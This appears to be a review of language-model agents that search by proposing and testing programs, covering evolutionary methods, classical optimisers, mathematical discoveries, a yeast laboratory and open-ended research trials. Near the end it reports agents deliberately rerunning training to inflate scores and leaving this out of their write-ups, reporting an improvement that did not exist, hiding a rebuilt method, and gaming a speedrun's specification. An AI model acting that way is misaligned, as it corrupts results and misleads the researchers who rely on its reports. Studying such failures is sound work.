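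Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A single run can be misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the strategy that looked worst on one task with one run was the best with forty runs.

On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, independent sampling and sequential sampling both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten Kaggle competitions, sequential sampling beat the tree-search agent AIDE on six, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. Even the baselines needed some feedback in the Kaggle competitions, where the researchers had to let the model repair its crashed programs because first drafts almost never ran.

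### Prompts and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, suggests where to put large and small circles, and names a suitable software library. With this expert advice, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs, compared with one run out of three when the prompt only described the problem. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but if ShinkaEvolve had expert advice and a rival didn't, a researcher comparing them could easily credit the search strategy with the prompt's contribution.

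Giving every method the expert prompt doesn't make the test fair. The prompt lowered independent sampling's result from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's advice corrects mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve, which would make it less useful to methods that make different mistakes. For the main comparison, they gave all three methods the plain description.

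How a problem is formulated can matter even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two stops going negative beyond some distance from zero, and the product of these distances can't fall below a certain constant. Any example function gives an upper limit on that constant. In AlphaEvolve's version of the problem, a program builds the function from four polynomial terms, with only three numbers to choose. Every method in the table reached 0.3521, a small improvement on the earlier record of 0.3523.

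Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as searching the old formulation had. Restricting the circle-packing problem worsened the results, and all three methods stopped at a packing of 2.514 when no circle could have a radius above 0.1.

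The researchers conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. This is convincing for the uncertainty inequality, where people made the decisive change. But a problem with only three numbers to choose is a poor test of search algorithms, since any reasonable method should find the best values. On the kissing number and the second autocorrelation inequality, the methods had the same search space but got clearly different results. Luck may explain some of the difference, because ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each problem.

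### Choosing scaffolds by noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches in which each candidate was a scaffold, a short program that could call GPT-4.1 nano up to ten times to answer a competition mathematics question. The evaluator measured accuracy on 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times. They then tested the winning scaffolds on questions from 2025.

On the new questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every search method, including independent sampling. The accuracy of a hand-written rule, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts, fell by only about 5 points and ended up higher than that of any search method. The new questions were probably harder, but selection bias explains much of the remaining drop. When the researchers repeated the original test ten times, the winning scaffolds scored lower than they had during the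 search. In these repeated tests, the scaffold found by ShinkaEvolve had a 49 per cent chance of beating the one found by independent sampling in a single run, so there was no sign that the more elaborate search had helped.

Measuring every scaffold accurately would be expensive, because each question would need more than 60 repeats to bring the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to half a percentage point. The researchers suggest retesting only the best fifth of the scaffolds, which costs about half as much as testing all of them on the larger set. With this procedure, independent sampling found a better scaffold, one that was about as accurate as taking the most common of ten answers.

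### Equal numbers of programs or equal tokens

Many comparisons with independent sampling allow both methods the same number of programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini, and measured the tokens used per program. An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contained the parent program and part of the archive. An independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000, about a sixth as many on average.

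With equal tokens, evolution's best scores on the Heilbronn problem were 23 to 28 per cent higher than independent sampling's. In the other 12 combinations of task and system, evolution was at most 5 per cent ahead, and in one it was slightly behind. The researchers argue that evolution's advantage is often an accounting artefact. Their figures suggest that accounting has a smaller effect, since the average ratio of evolution's score to independent sampling's fell only from 1.09 with equal numbers of programs to 1.07 with equal tokens.

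Removing invalid programs made a bigger difference on a task that involved scheduling 300 transactions. Evolution had appeared five times better because its winning program scheduled only 3 of them, which the evaluator accepted. After the researchers excluded such programs, evolution's lead was between 2 and 4 per cent.

Evolution led independent sampling by 1 to 4 per cent on circle packing, which can be a large improvement on a problem where AlphaEvolve had raised the record by less than 0.1 per cent. The comparison also stops when the independent samples run out, and the evolutionary runs were still improving at that point.

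Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, separated the value of feedback from the value of an archive. In November 2026, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. In one method, independent refinement, the model writes a program and revises it using its test results, for six turns in all, then starts again from scratch. In another, FlashEvolve, the model usually starts each new attempt from the best program so far.

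| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (the researchers' version) | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

Independent refinement beat independent sampling by 133 points while testing little more than half as many programs, so the test results were worth the tokens they used. ShinkaEvolve also uses feedback, but archived programs filled almost half of each prompt and left enough tokens for only 27 tests. In another batch, it still trailed FlashEvolve by 108 points with twice the tokens, so the small number of tests was not its only weakness.

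These results support Gideoni and colleagues' view that elaborate evolutionary systems add little, but also show that a simple method can do much better when it revises its earlier outputs. The benefit of revision may depend on the problem, because FlashEvolve's lead over independent sampling on two other sets of problems was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How TPE and CMA-ES choose candidates

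The baselines so far use a language model. Classical optimisers use only numbers, and two of them appear often in these studies.

TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It divides past candidates into a good group, such as the best tenth, and the rest. It then estimates how common each setting is in the two groups, and tests a candidate with a high value of

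(frequency among good candidates) / (frequency among the rest)

Suppose 40 per cent of the good candidates have a learning rate close to 0.04, but only 10 per cent of the rest do. The ratio is 4, so TPE favours that region over one that is equally common in both groups, where the ratio is 1.

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws candidates from a normal distribution with a centre, an overall size, and a shape described by a covariance matrix. After scoring a group of candidates, the algorithm moves the centre towards the best ones and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lie. If good candidates tend to combine large batch sizes with high learning rates, later groups will contain more such combinations.

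### Classical optimisers on autoresearch

In March 2026, *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* by Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared nine methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. A program extracted 14 settings from his training script, including the network's depth, batch sizes and learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each. Most methods could change only these settings, but one agent could rewrite the whole script. It received the current best version and the history in a prompt, and had no tools.

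Each method ran three times, with different random seeds, for 24 hours of training on one GPU. The time that language models spent thinking did not count, which favours them. Every run began with Karpathy's default recipe, which scores about 0.991 bits per byte, and lower is better. These are the main results:

| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation between seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
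|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid, with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC, another Bayesian optimiser | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
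| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the best classical methods without closing it. For Opus 4.6, the remaining gap to TPE is 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error, which is too small to tell which is better. Qwen's gap is 0.0046, or 1.6 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. TPE's lead over random search is more than six standard errors, so past scores clearly helped TPE choose better settings.

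Asking Qwen to choose values for the 14 settings gave the weakest result in the table. It made very small changes, so its candidates stayed close to the default recipe, and its final score was worse than random search's. The researchers had turned off Qwen's reasoning mode and didn't test Opus 4.6 on this version of the task, so a stronger model might have done much better.

#### Running out of memory

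A large network or batch can exceed the GPU's memory and crash the trial. TPE learned to avoid such settings, and only 11 per cent of its trials failed. By comparison, 48 per cent of trials failed with LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict the scores of untested settings, even though the model's input showed which earlier trials had crashed. Ferreira and colleagues see this as evidence that language models struggle to keep track of a search, and conclude that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying varied settings.

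The crashes used little of the 24-hour budget because each took less than 30 seconds. Random search averaged 568 trials and TPE 317, but about 250 and 280 of these finished without failing, a difference too small to explain the gap in their scores. Qwen did not get a good result even though it almost never ran out of memory when it chose the settings. The failure rate seems more useful as a sign of whether a method has learned from its results. If the budget had been 300 trials instead of 24 hours, the failures would have hurt random search far more.

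### Centaur

Centaur, the hybrid in the table, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES chooses the candidate in about 70 per cent of the trials. In the others, the model receives CMA-ES's proposal, the five best candidates, the last 20 results, and the centre, size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from. It can accept the proposal or replace it. In either case, CMA-ES uses the score to update its distribution.

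In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batches of 61 sequences and attention across the full text in every layer. Qwen changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to short-range attention, which takes less compute. These changes produced a new best score. CMA-ES uses no prior information about hardware or attention, so it could have found that these changes help only by testing them.

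With Opus 4.6, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors. This is promising, but three seeds are too few to be confident in the result. Ferreira and colleagues say that Centaur outperforms every classical method even with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. That version scored 0.9766, only 0.0002 better than TPE, and the difference could easily be chance.

It is also unclear how much the model's own proposals contributed. In the run the researchers examined, the model made 32 per cent of the proposals and found 25 per cent of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than CMA-ES's. They may still have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES's sampling to a better region. Raising Qwen3.5-27B's share of the candidates to 80 per cent worsened the score to 0.9902.

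Centaur has done badly on other problems. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 tasks, including test functions, chemical reactions and the tuning of neural networks. Centaur finished behind Ax, a standard Bayesian optimisation package, on all 11. This may be because Centaur runs CMA-ES alone for the first several steps, so the model can't use its knowledge when there are few results to learn from.

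### Problems without meaning

*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a paper from a workshop at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested language models on a shifted ellipsoid. This is a smooth mathematical bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − sᵢ)²

The weights wᵢ set the steepness in each direction, and the shift s is the location of the lowest point. The searcher proposes values of x and receives only the resulting f(x). With equal budgets and five seeds, the language model did better than random search but much worse than TPE. A hybrid of TPE and the language model had the best average, but both its results and the language model's varied widely between seeds.

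The paper concludes that current models lack strong enough built-in assumptions for autonomous discovery and need to work with an explicit optimiser. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it only tests how well a model searches using numbers alone, which is what TPE was designed for. An agent tuning a neural network can start from learning rates that usually work, but the lowest point of a shifted ellipsoid could be anywhere, so prior knowledge doesn't help the model find it.

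A model that recognised the shape could still do very well if it could run code. For a bowl in the form above, with d variables, it could calculate the lowest point exactly from 2d + 1 well-chosen measurements. Models sometimes recognise test functions. In the study with Opus 4.8, two systems found the lowest point of a well-known function on their first attempt, because it lay at the centre of the range. The researchers moved the lowest points and renamed the variables, but an agent without the statistical optimiser still sometimes identified a function from its scores.

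In the same study, LLAMBO compared better with Ax when it knew what the variables meant. With no description of a ten-variable test function, it ended 17.4 units from the optimum, compared with 19.3 for evenly spread random points and 4.3 for Ax. On three neural-network tuning tasks, where it knew what the settings meant, it beat Ax on two. These are different problems, so that knowledge may not explain the whole difference. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* tested its agent on the same tasks with and without knowledge of what the variables meant, and the agent did better with it.

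### Newer models and open code editing

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen et al., October 2026) compared seven models, all able to run code, with a Gaussian-process optimiser on five tasks. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to beat the optimiser on all five, although it led by only 0.534 to 0.531 on chip design. Three of the other models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged lower than the optimiser. For most of the models, much of the average came from molecular design, where the optimiser was weak. On the other four tasks, only GPT-6 Astra averaged higher than the optimiser.

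In the same month, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, compared code-editing agents with TPE on Karpathy's autoresearch code. They replaced his single objective with nine efficiency targets, such as the fewest parameters or the least memory, and required every candidate to score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each system had up to 100 experiments per target. TPE could adjust only a fixed list of settings, while sequential search, a simple greedy method that they ran with Claude Opus 5, could rewrite the program. On four of the targets, where lower is better, the results were:

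| Target | Starting recipe | TPE | Sequential search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 |
| Training time to reach 1.05 (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Working memory per request after training (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 |

TPE finished last of the seven systems on all nine targets. To reduce the parameter count, agents discovered looped transformers, which pass the data through the same block of weights several times. TPE couldn't propose this design because no setting on its list made layers share weights. The researchers trained every candidate with the same random seed, so luck may have helped some stay below the 1.05 limit, but it is unlikely to explain differences this large.

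This is consistent with the earlier result, in which TPE and Opus 4.6 performed almost equally. The goal in that test was the lowest val_bpb after five minutes, and tuning 14 settings well was enough to compete with edited code. The new targets favour changes to the program's structure, so a search limited to a fixed list of settings is at a greater disadvantage. The agents in the new test also used a newer model, which nobody tested with the same fixed list, so the comparison can't separate the benefits of open code editing from those of a better model.

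As in *FML-bench*, a simple greedy search did well among the systems that could edit code. Sequential search ranked second overall with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, ranked first with Opus 5 but fell well behind sequential search with GPT-6 Astra, where it used an average of only 30 of its 100 experiments.

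## What these agents have achieved, and where they fall short

The clearest successes of propose-and-test agents come from mathematics, where a short program can often check a new object exactly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) reported a trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. The paper includes the failures, even on problems the researchers tried only briefly, so it gives a fairer picture than a list of new records would.

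On most of these problems, each candidate was a search program rather than a mathematical object. The program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of objects. The researchers call this *search mode*. It finds good objects, but the programs are hard to interpret. In *generalizer mode*, a program has to build the object at any size, and the evaluator scores it on many sizes. This is harder, but it can produce a general construction that mathematicians can study.

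### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

Both of the following discoveries came from generalizer mode. They concern a grid in which each coordinate runs from 0 to p − 1, for some prime number p, and a line that leaves one side of the grid comes back in on the opposite side. In three dimensions the grid has p³ points. A *Kakeya set* contains a complete line in every possible direction, and the problem is to find the smallest one. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

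p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. That is 53 of the 125 points when p is 5, and 266,501 of about 1.03 million when p is 101. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement lies entirely in what is left over, which grows no faster than p.

The evaluator could test the construction only on particular primes. To show that it works for all primes, the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, another Google system, which produced a proof and the formula above. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. AlphaEvolve also found a good construction in four dimensions, but its proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. That construction was also close to a published one. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper, although it may have been in the language model's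 training data.

In a *Nikodym set*, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve built a promising three-dimensional example out of complicated surfaces that were difficult to analyse with Deep Think. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument, which gave a set smaller than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known. For large p, it leaves out roughly 2.4 × p² × log p points. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's version as a starting point for human intuition.

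In another experiment, on Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve did much better after it was told what result was possible. On certain two-dimensional grids with q² points, mathematicians already knew sets that leave out about q^1.5 of them. Without help, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out roughly q log q points, which is about one-eleventh as many when q is 10,201. The researchers then told it that q^1.5 was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result. Researchers can't give this hint with confidence on an open problem, because they don't know what is possible.

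Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem wrote the prompt. They think it excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. The strength of the language model also matters. A cheap model beat the published record on an easier problem about functions for a few dollars, but it could not find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions. The simple baselines on AlphaEvolve's problems also showed that a good result doesn't prove the evolutionary part of the system was necessary.

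### Zarankiewicz numbers for thirty dollars

Researchers outside the large companies can now get results of this kind. In May 2026, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenEvolve to the problem of how many squares you can fill in a grid with m rows and n columns if no three rows and three columns may cross in nine filled squares. This maximum is called a Zarankiewicz number.

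The researchers tried 51 grid sizes, 44 of which had no known exact answer. Each size took at least 300 iterations and cost between $15 and $30. The cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many of the programs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote others early in each search, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it later. A program earned a point for every filled square in a valid grid, twice as many if it tied the record for that search, and four times as many if it beat the record. To give some credit for near misses, the scoring also included a small bonus for a second grid that could break the rule, which was larger the less the grid broke it.

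In three of the open cases, the best grid reached an upper limit that other mathematicians had already proved, so the exact number is now known. It is 116 for 11 × 21, 121 for 11 × 22 and 132 for 12 × 22. In the other 41 cases, the grids give only lower limits, and Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier explicit lower limits at these sizes to compare them with. The agent found the best grid for only four of the seven sizes with known answers, so some of the 41 new limits are probably below the true number.

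The three exact values are also less new than they look. A 12 × 22 grid has 220 sets of three rows. Under the rule, each set can be filled together in at most two columns, so the grid can contain at most 440 filled triples. A column with six filled squares contains 20 triples, so 22 such columns contain exactly 440. Spreading the same 132 squares unevenly across the columns would produce more. So 132 is the maximum, and a grid that reaches it must have six filled squares in every column and every set of three rows filled together in exactly two columns.

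Combinatorialists know this object as a Hadamard 3-design, and the agent's other two finds are pieces of it. The design comes from a 12 × 12 array of plus and minus ones that Jacques Hadamard published in 1893. Removing any row leaves 121 filled squares, the second of the three values. Then removing a column with five filled squares leaves 116, the third.

That is still useful to someone who needs the answer and has never heard of Hadamard designs. But it fits Georgiev and colleagues' description of what these systems do well, and it leaves open how much of the result came from search and how much from recall. Two of the seven programs that reached an exact value, whether already known or new, did little more than print a stored grid.

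### Faster encryption

Running time is another score that a program can measure directly, though the evaluator must also check that the faster code still works. In May 2026, Gorantala and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. The method protects privacy but is very slow. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the slowest routine they worked on, bootstrapping, from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two other operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. Experts had written the starting code, which makes these gains more impressive than the same gains over a default recipe.

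Three edits produced most of the improvement in bootstrapping. AlphaEvolve first unrolled a loop to reuse data that was already loaded, which reduced the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8. It then split a large array in two so that the chip could load one part while computing with the other, which reduced the time to 6.3. Finally, it cut the remaining time by more than a third by removing a conversion to 8-bit integers, which was unnecessary because the values ran only from 0 to 255 and the 16-bit format already in use can hold those exactly. Unrolling a loop is a textbook technique, but a programmer has to understand both the encryption scheme and the chip to see that the conversion was redundant.

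People shaped the search throughout. They wrote the prompts, which listed promising kinds of optimisation, and decided which parts of the code AlphaEvolve could change. At first they let it change only the polynomial multiplication, and the whole operation got no faster. The operation got faster once they let AlphaEvolve change more of the code and scored the complete operation. They also had to fix the evaluator, because an early version didn't test every entry in a lookup table, so a program could have scored well while getting the untested entries wrong. A human programmer reviewed the winning code before it went into the library. Unlike the check on a filled grid, tests on sample inputs can't guarantee that a program is correct, and Gorantala and colleagues say that proving automatically that the old and new code are equivalent remains an unsolved problem.

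### A yeast laboratory

A laboratory test takes hours or days, so an agent can run far fewer. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies how baker's yeast copes with harmful substances. The system runs on Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 30 September 2026), presents it as an AI scientist that needs minimal human intervention.

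The hypotheses came from inductive logic programming, an older kind of AI, and a statistical model, not from the language model. The first looked for patterns in a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, and the second linked those patterns to the levels of amino acids in the cells, which gave 1,933 hypotheses. One was that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o then designed an experiment for each selected hypothesis. A second agent chose the best of several plans, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots.

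The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with the harmful substance, with an added nutrient, with both and with neither. They then measured how much the yeast had grown and what the cells contained. Each experiment also included a control nutrient that, according to the statistical model, should make no difference. People prepared the stock solutions, moved some of the plates, carried files between machines that weren't connected, and checked every plan for safety.

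| Added nutrient and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Different from the control nutrient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Unclear | No |
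| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | Unclear | No |

Three predictions were right, three were wrong and three were unclear, so when there was an effect, the system predicted its direction no better than chance. To explain the effect, the system hypothesized that adding the nutrient would raise its level inside the cell, and that the higher level would change the cell's resistance. Both changes occurred as predicted only in the experiment with arginine and caffeine.

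Brunnsåker and colleagues report several interactions that they believe nobody had described before, and these may be real discoveries even where the prediction failed. It is less clear how much credit the system deserves, because the study, like the ligand search by La Agente Óptima, had no rival method for choosing experiments. The control nutrients offer a rough substitute, and in each of the first seven experiments the control also had a statistically significant effect. With formic acid, the control changed the yeast's growth far more than glutamate did. Amino acids seem to affect stressed yeast rather often, so choosing nutrients and stresses at random might have revealed new interactions at a similar rate.

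The arginine result looks the most solid. With caffeine present, each extra millimole of arginine per litre reduced growth by a further 19 per cent. For an increase of five millimoles per litre, that compounds to a reduction of about 65 per cent, twice the 32 per cent for the control at the same dose.

Eight of the nine hypotheses came from the original list. The software picked out the ninth, aminoadipate, after analysing data from an earlier experiment with formic acid. This was the only time a result led to a new proposal, so the study shows that a laboratory can use its results to choose new hypotheses, but it provides very little evidence of how well the system would search over many rounds.

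### Two unpublished research questions

Yeast growth can be measured as a number, but for many research questions nobody can write an evaluator in advance, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from summer 2026, addresses this with a "shadow evaluation". The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked people who had worked on that paper to review the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

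There were two such papers. One was about how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has shifted away from what the model can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 of model use, GPU time and full web access.

In trial runs, the agents committed to an approach too soon. The researchers therefore added a rule that an agent could not begin writing its paper for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough. The rule didn't prevent the problem. The agent on the personas question planned to compare three methods over 42 hours, but it got encouraging results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small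 tests on artificial data. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Because the agents tended to try their most ambitious idea first and tested it weakly, they discarded good ideas early and were left with the weaker ones.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that something was impossible in general. Both reviewers found the writing almost impenetrable. They were more positive about the start of each project, where the agents' hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help.

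More surprisingly, the agents had plenty of warning. In about fifteen rounds of reviewing drafts, their own reviewer agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither looked for a different approach. It isn't clear how good this reviewer was, since it never saw a paper that deserved to pass. But its verdict was right both times, and the agents could have started again while they still had most of their money.

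The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, in case Opus 4.8 or its scaffold had caused the earlier failure. This agent failed differently, spending most of the $3,000 on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. The money ran out in just over two days. The agent did find real data to test its detector on, but again it produced nothing new.

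Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have influenced how it interpreted the logs. These limitations probably didn't turn good papers into clear rejections, but they make the diagnosis less certain than the result. Team members themselves disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were unable to abandon their first conclusions.

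### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's study, which Owen and Bye summarised in October 2026, is closer to the usual loop because it has a score. An agent had to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The researchers compared the gains from this method with those from a recent method invented by humans, which the agent had never seen.

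The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics usually trains the model only on whether each attempt succeeded. If a 200-line program fails, that result doesn't show which line was wrong. The new method also shows the model the error message, and then trains it to write, without seeing the message, what it would have written after seeing it. This gives the model feedback on every token.

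GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. When the researchers compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains from improper reruns, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even this seemed to come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model reported an improvement.

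The agents deliberately introduced selection bias through the improper reruns. When they stopped making progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. By contrast, the agents in the shadow evaluation reported their negative results honestly and gave up attractive claims too readily. This may be because they had no score to inflate, but the models and instructions were also different.

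GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the researchers were finishing the study, and the human method was probably in both models' training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding that method, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments and submitted something else. Familiarity with the method helped, but the agents still had trouble making it work, and neither matched the original paper's result.

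*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied here, the model's failure may reflect Anthropic's policy more than what such a model could do.

### Why some searches succeed

Differences in scoring may explain some of these results. A program can check a grid with certainty in a fraction of a second, so an agent can try hundreds of bad ideas. Autoresearch's gains also came from many short tests. The 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch AI's study would be enough for 36,000 of Autoresearch's five-minute experiments, but a serious post-training run takes much longer, and two runs of the same method give different scores. The shadow evaluation had no score, only a reviewer who repeatedly rejected the work.

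Different standards for success explain some of the pattern. In the Zarankiewicz search, Bhan and colleagues could report a new lower bound for any grid size that nobody had worked on, but an agent in the other two studies had to produce something as good as a strong human paper. AlphaEvolve's record would look much worse if it had to produce a mathematical idea of that quality for each of its 67 problems. The strength of the models can't explain the pattern, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old and cheap model, wrote a large share of the programs in the Zarankiewicz search, whereas Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 all failed at open-ended research.

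Good scoring isn't enough, either. The Zarankiewicz search missed three known answers although its evaluator was perfect, and AlphaEvolve needed a hint to match the known Nikodym sets. In both cases the evaluator could recognise a better object, but the agent did not find one unaided. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a related point about speed contests for training small language models, where scores are fairly clear and take little compute to obtain. One of the deepest advances was Muon, an optimiser developed by people in 2024, which cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The same post describes a system that made a piece of GPU code more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions in January 2026. The experts who had set that task judged the winning strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

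A precise score can also encourage agents to cheat. In another contest, the goal is to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on one GPU. According to the title of a post comparing three models, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first both in speed and in exploiting loopholes.

The more serious counterexamples are successes on tasks that nobody had specified precisely. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's claim that the model did this from a rather vague prompt. OpenAI says it saved researchers several weeks, although, as the shadow-evaluation paper points out, the 81-page document that accompanied the models doesn't mention it. If the account is right, an agent doesn't always need a carefully formulated problem. But the same model got only 15 per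 cent of the way when Epoch AI asked it for a new post-training method. The two results are consistent if the model is good at applying known methods, for which benchmarks provide the score, and much weaker at inventing new ones.

There is also evidence that AI is already speeding up research as a whole. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published in November 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. She had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted report, and Anthropic says only that it may be about to reach the threshold.

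This is compatible with the failures if people still do the parts that the agents did badly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but a percentage counts every decision equally. The agent on the personas question made thousands of choices in six days, most of them competent. The most damaging was to stop exploring after five hours, which a supervisor could have reversed with a single message.
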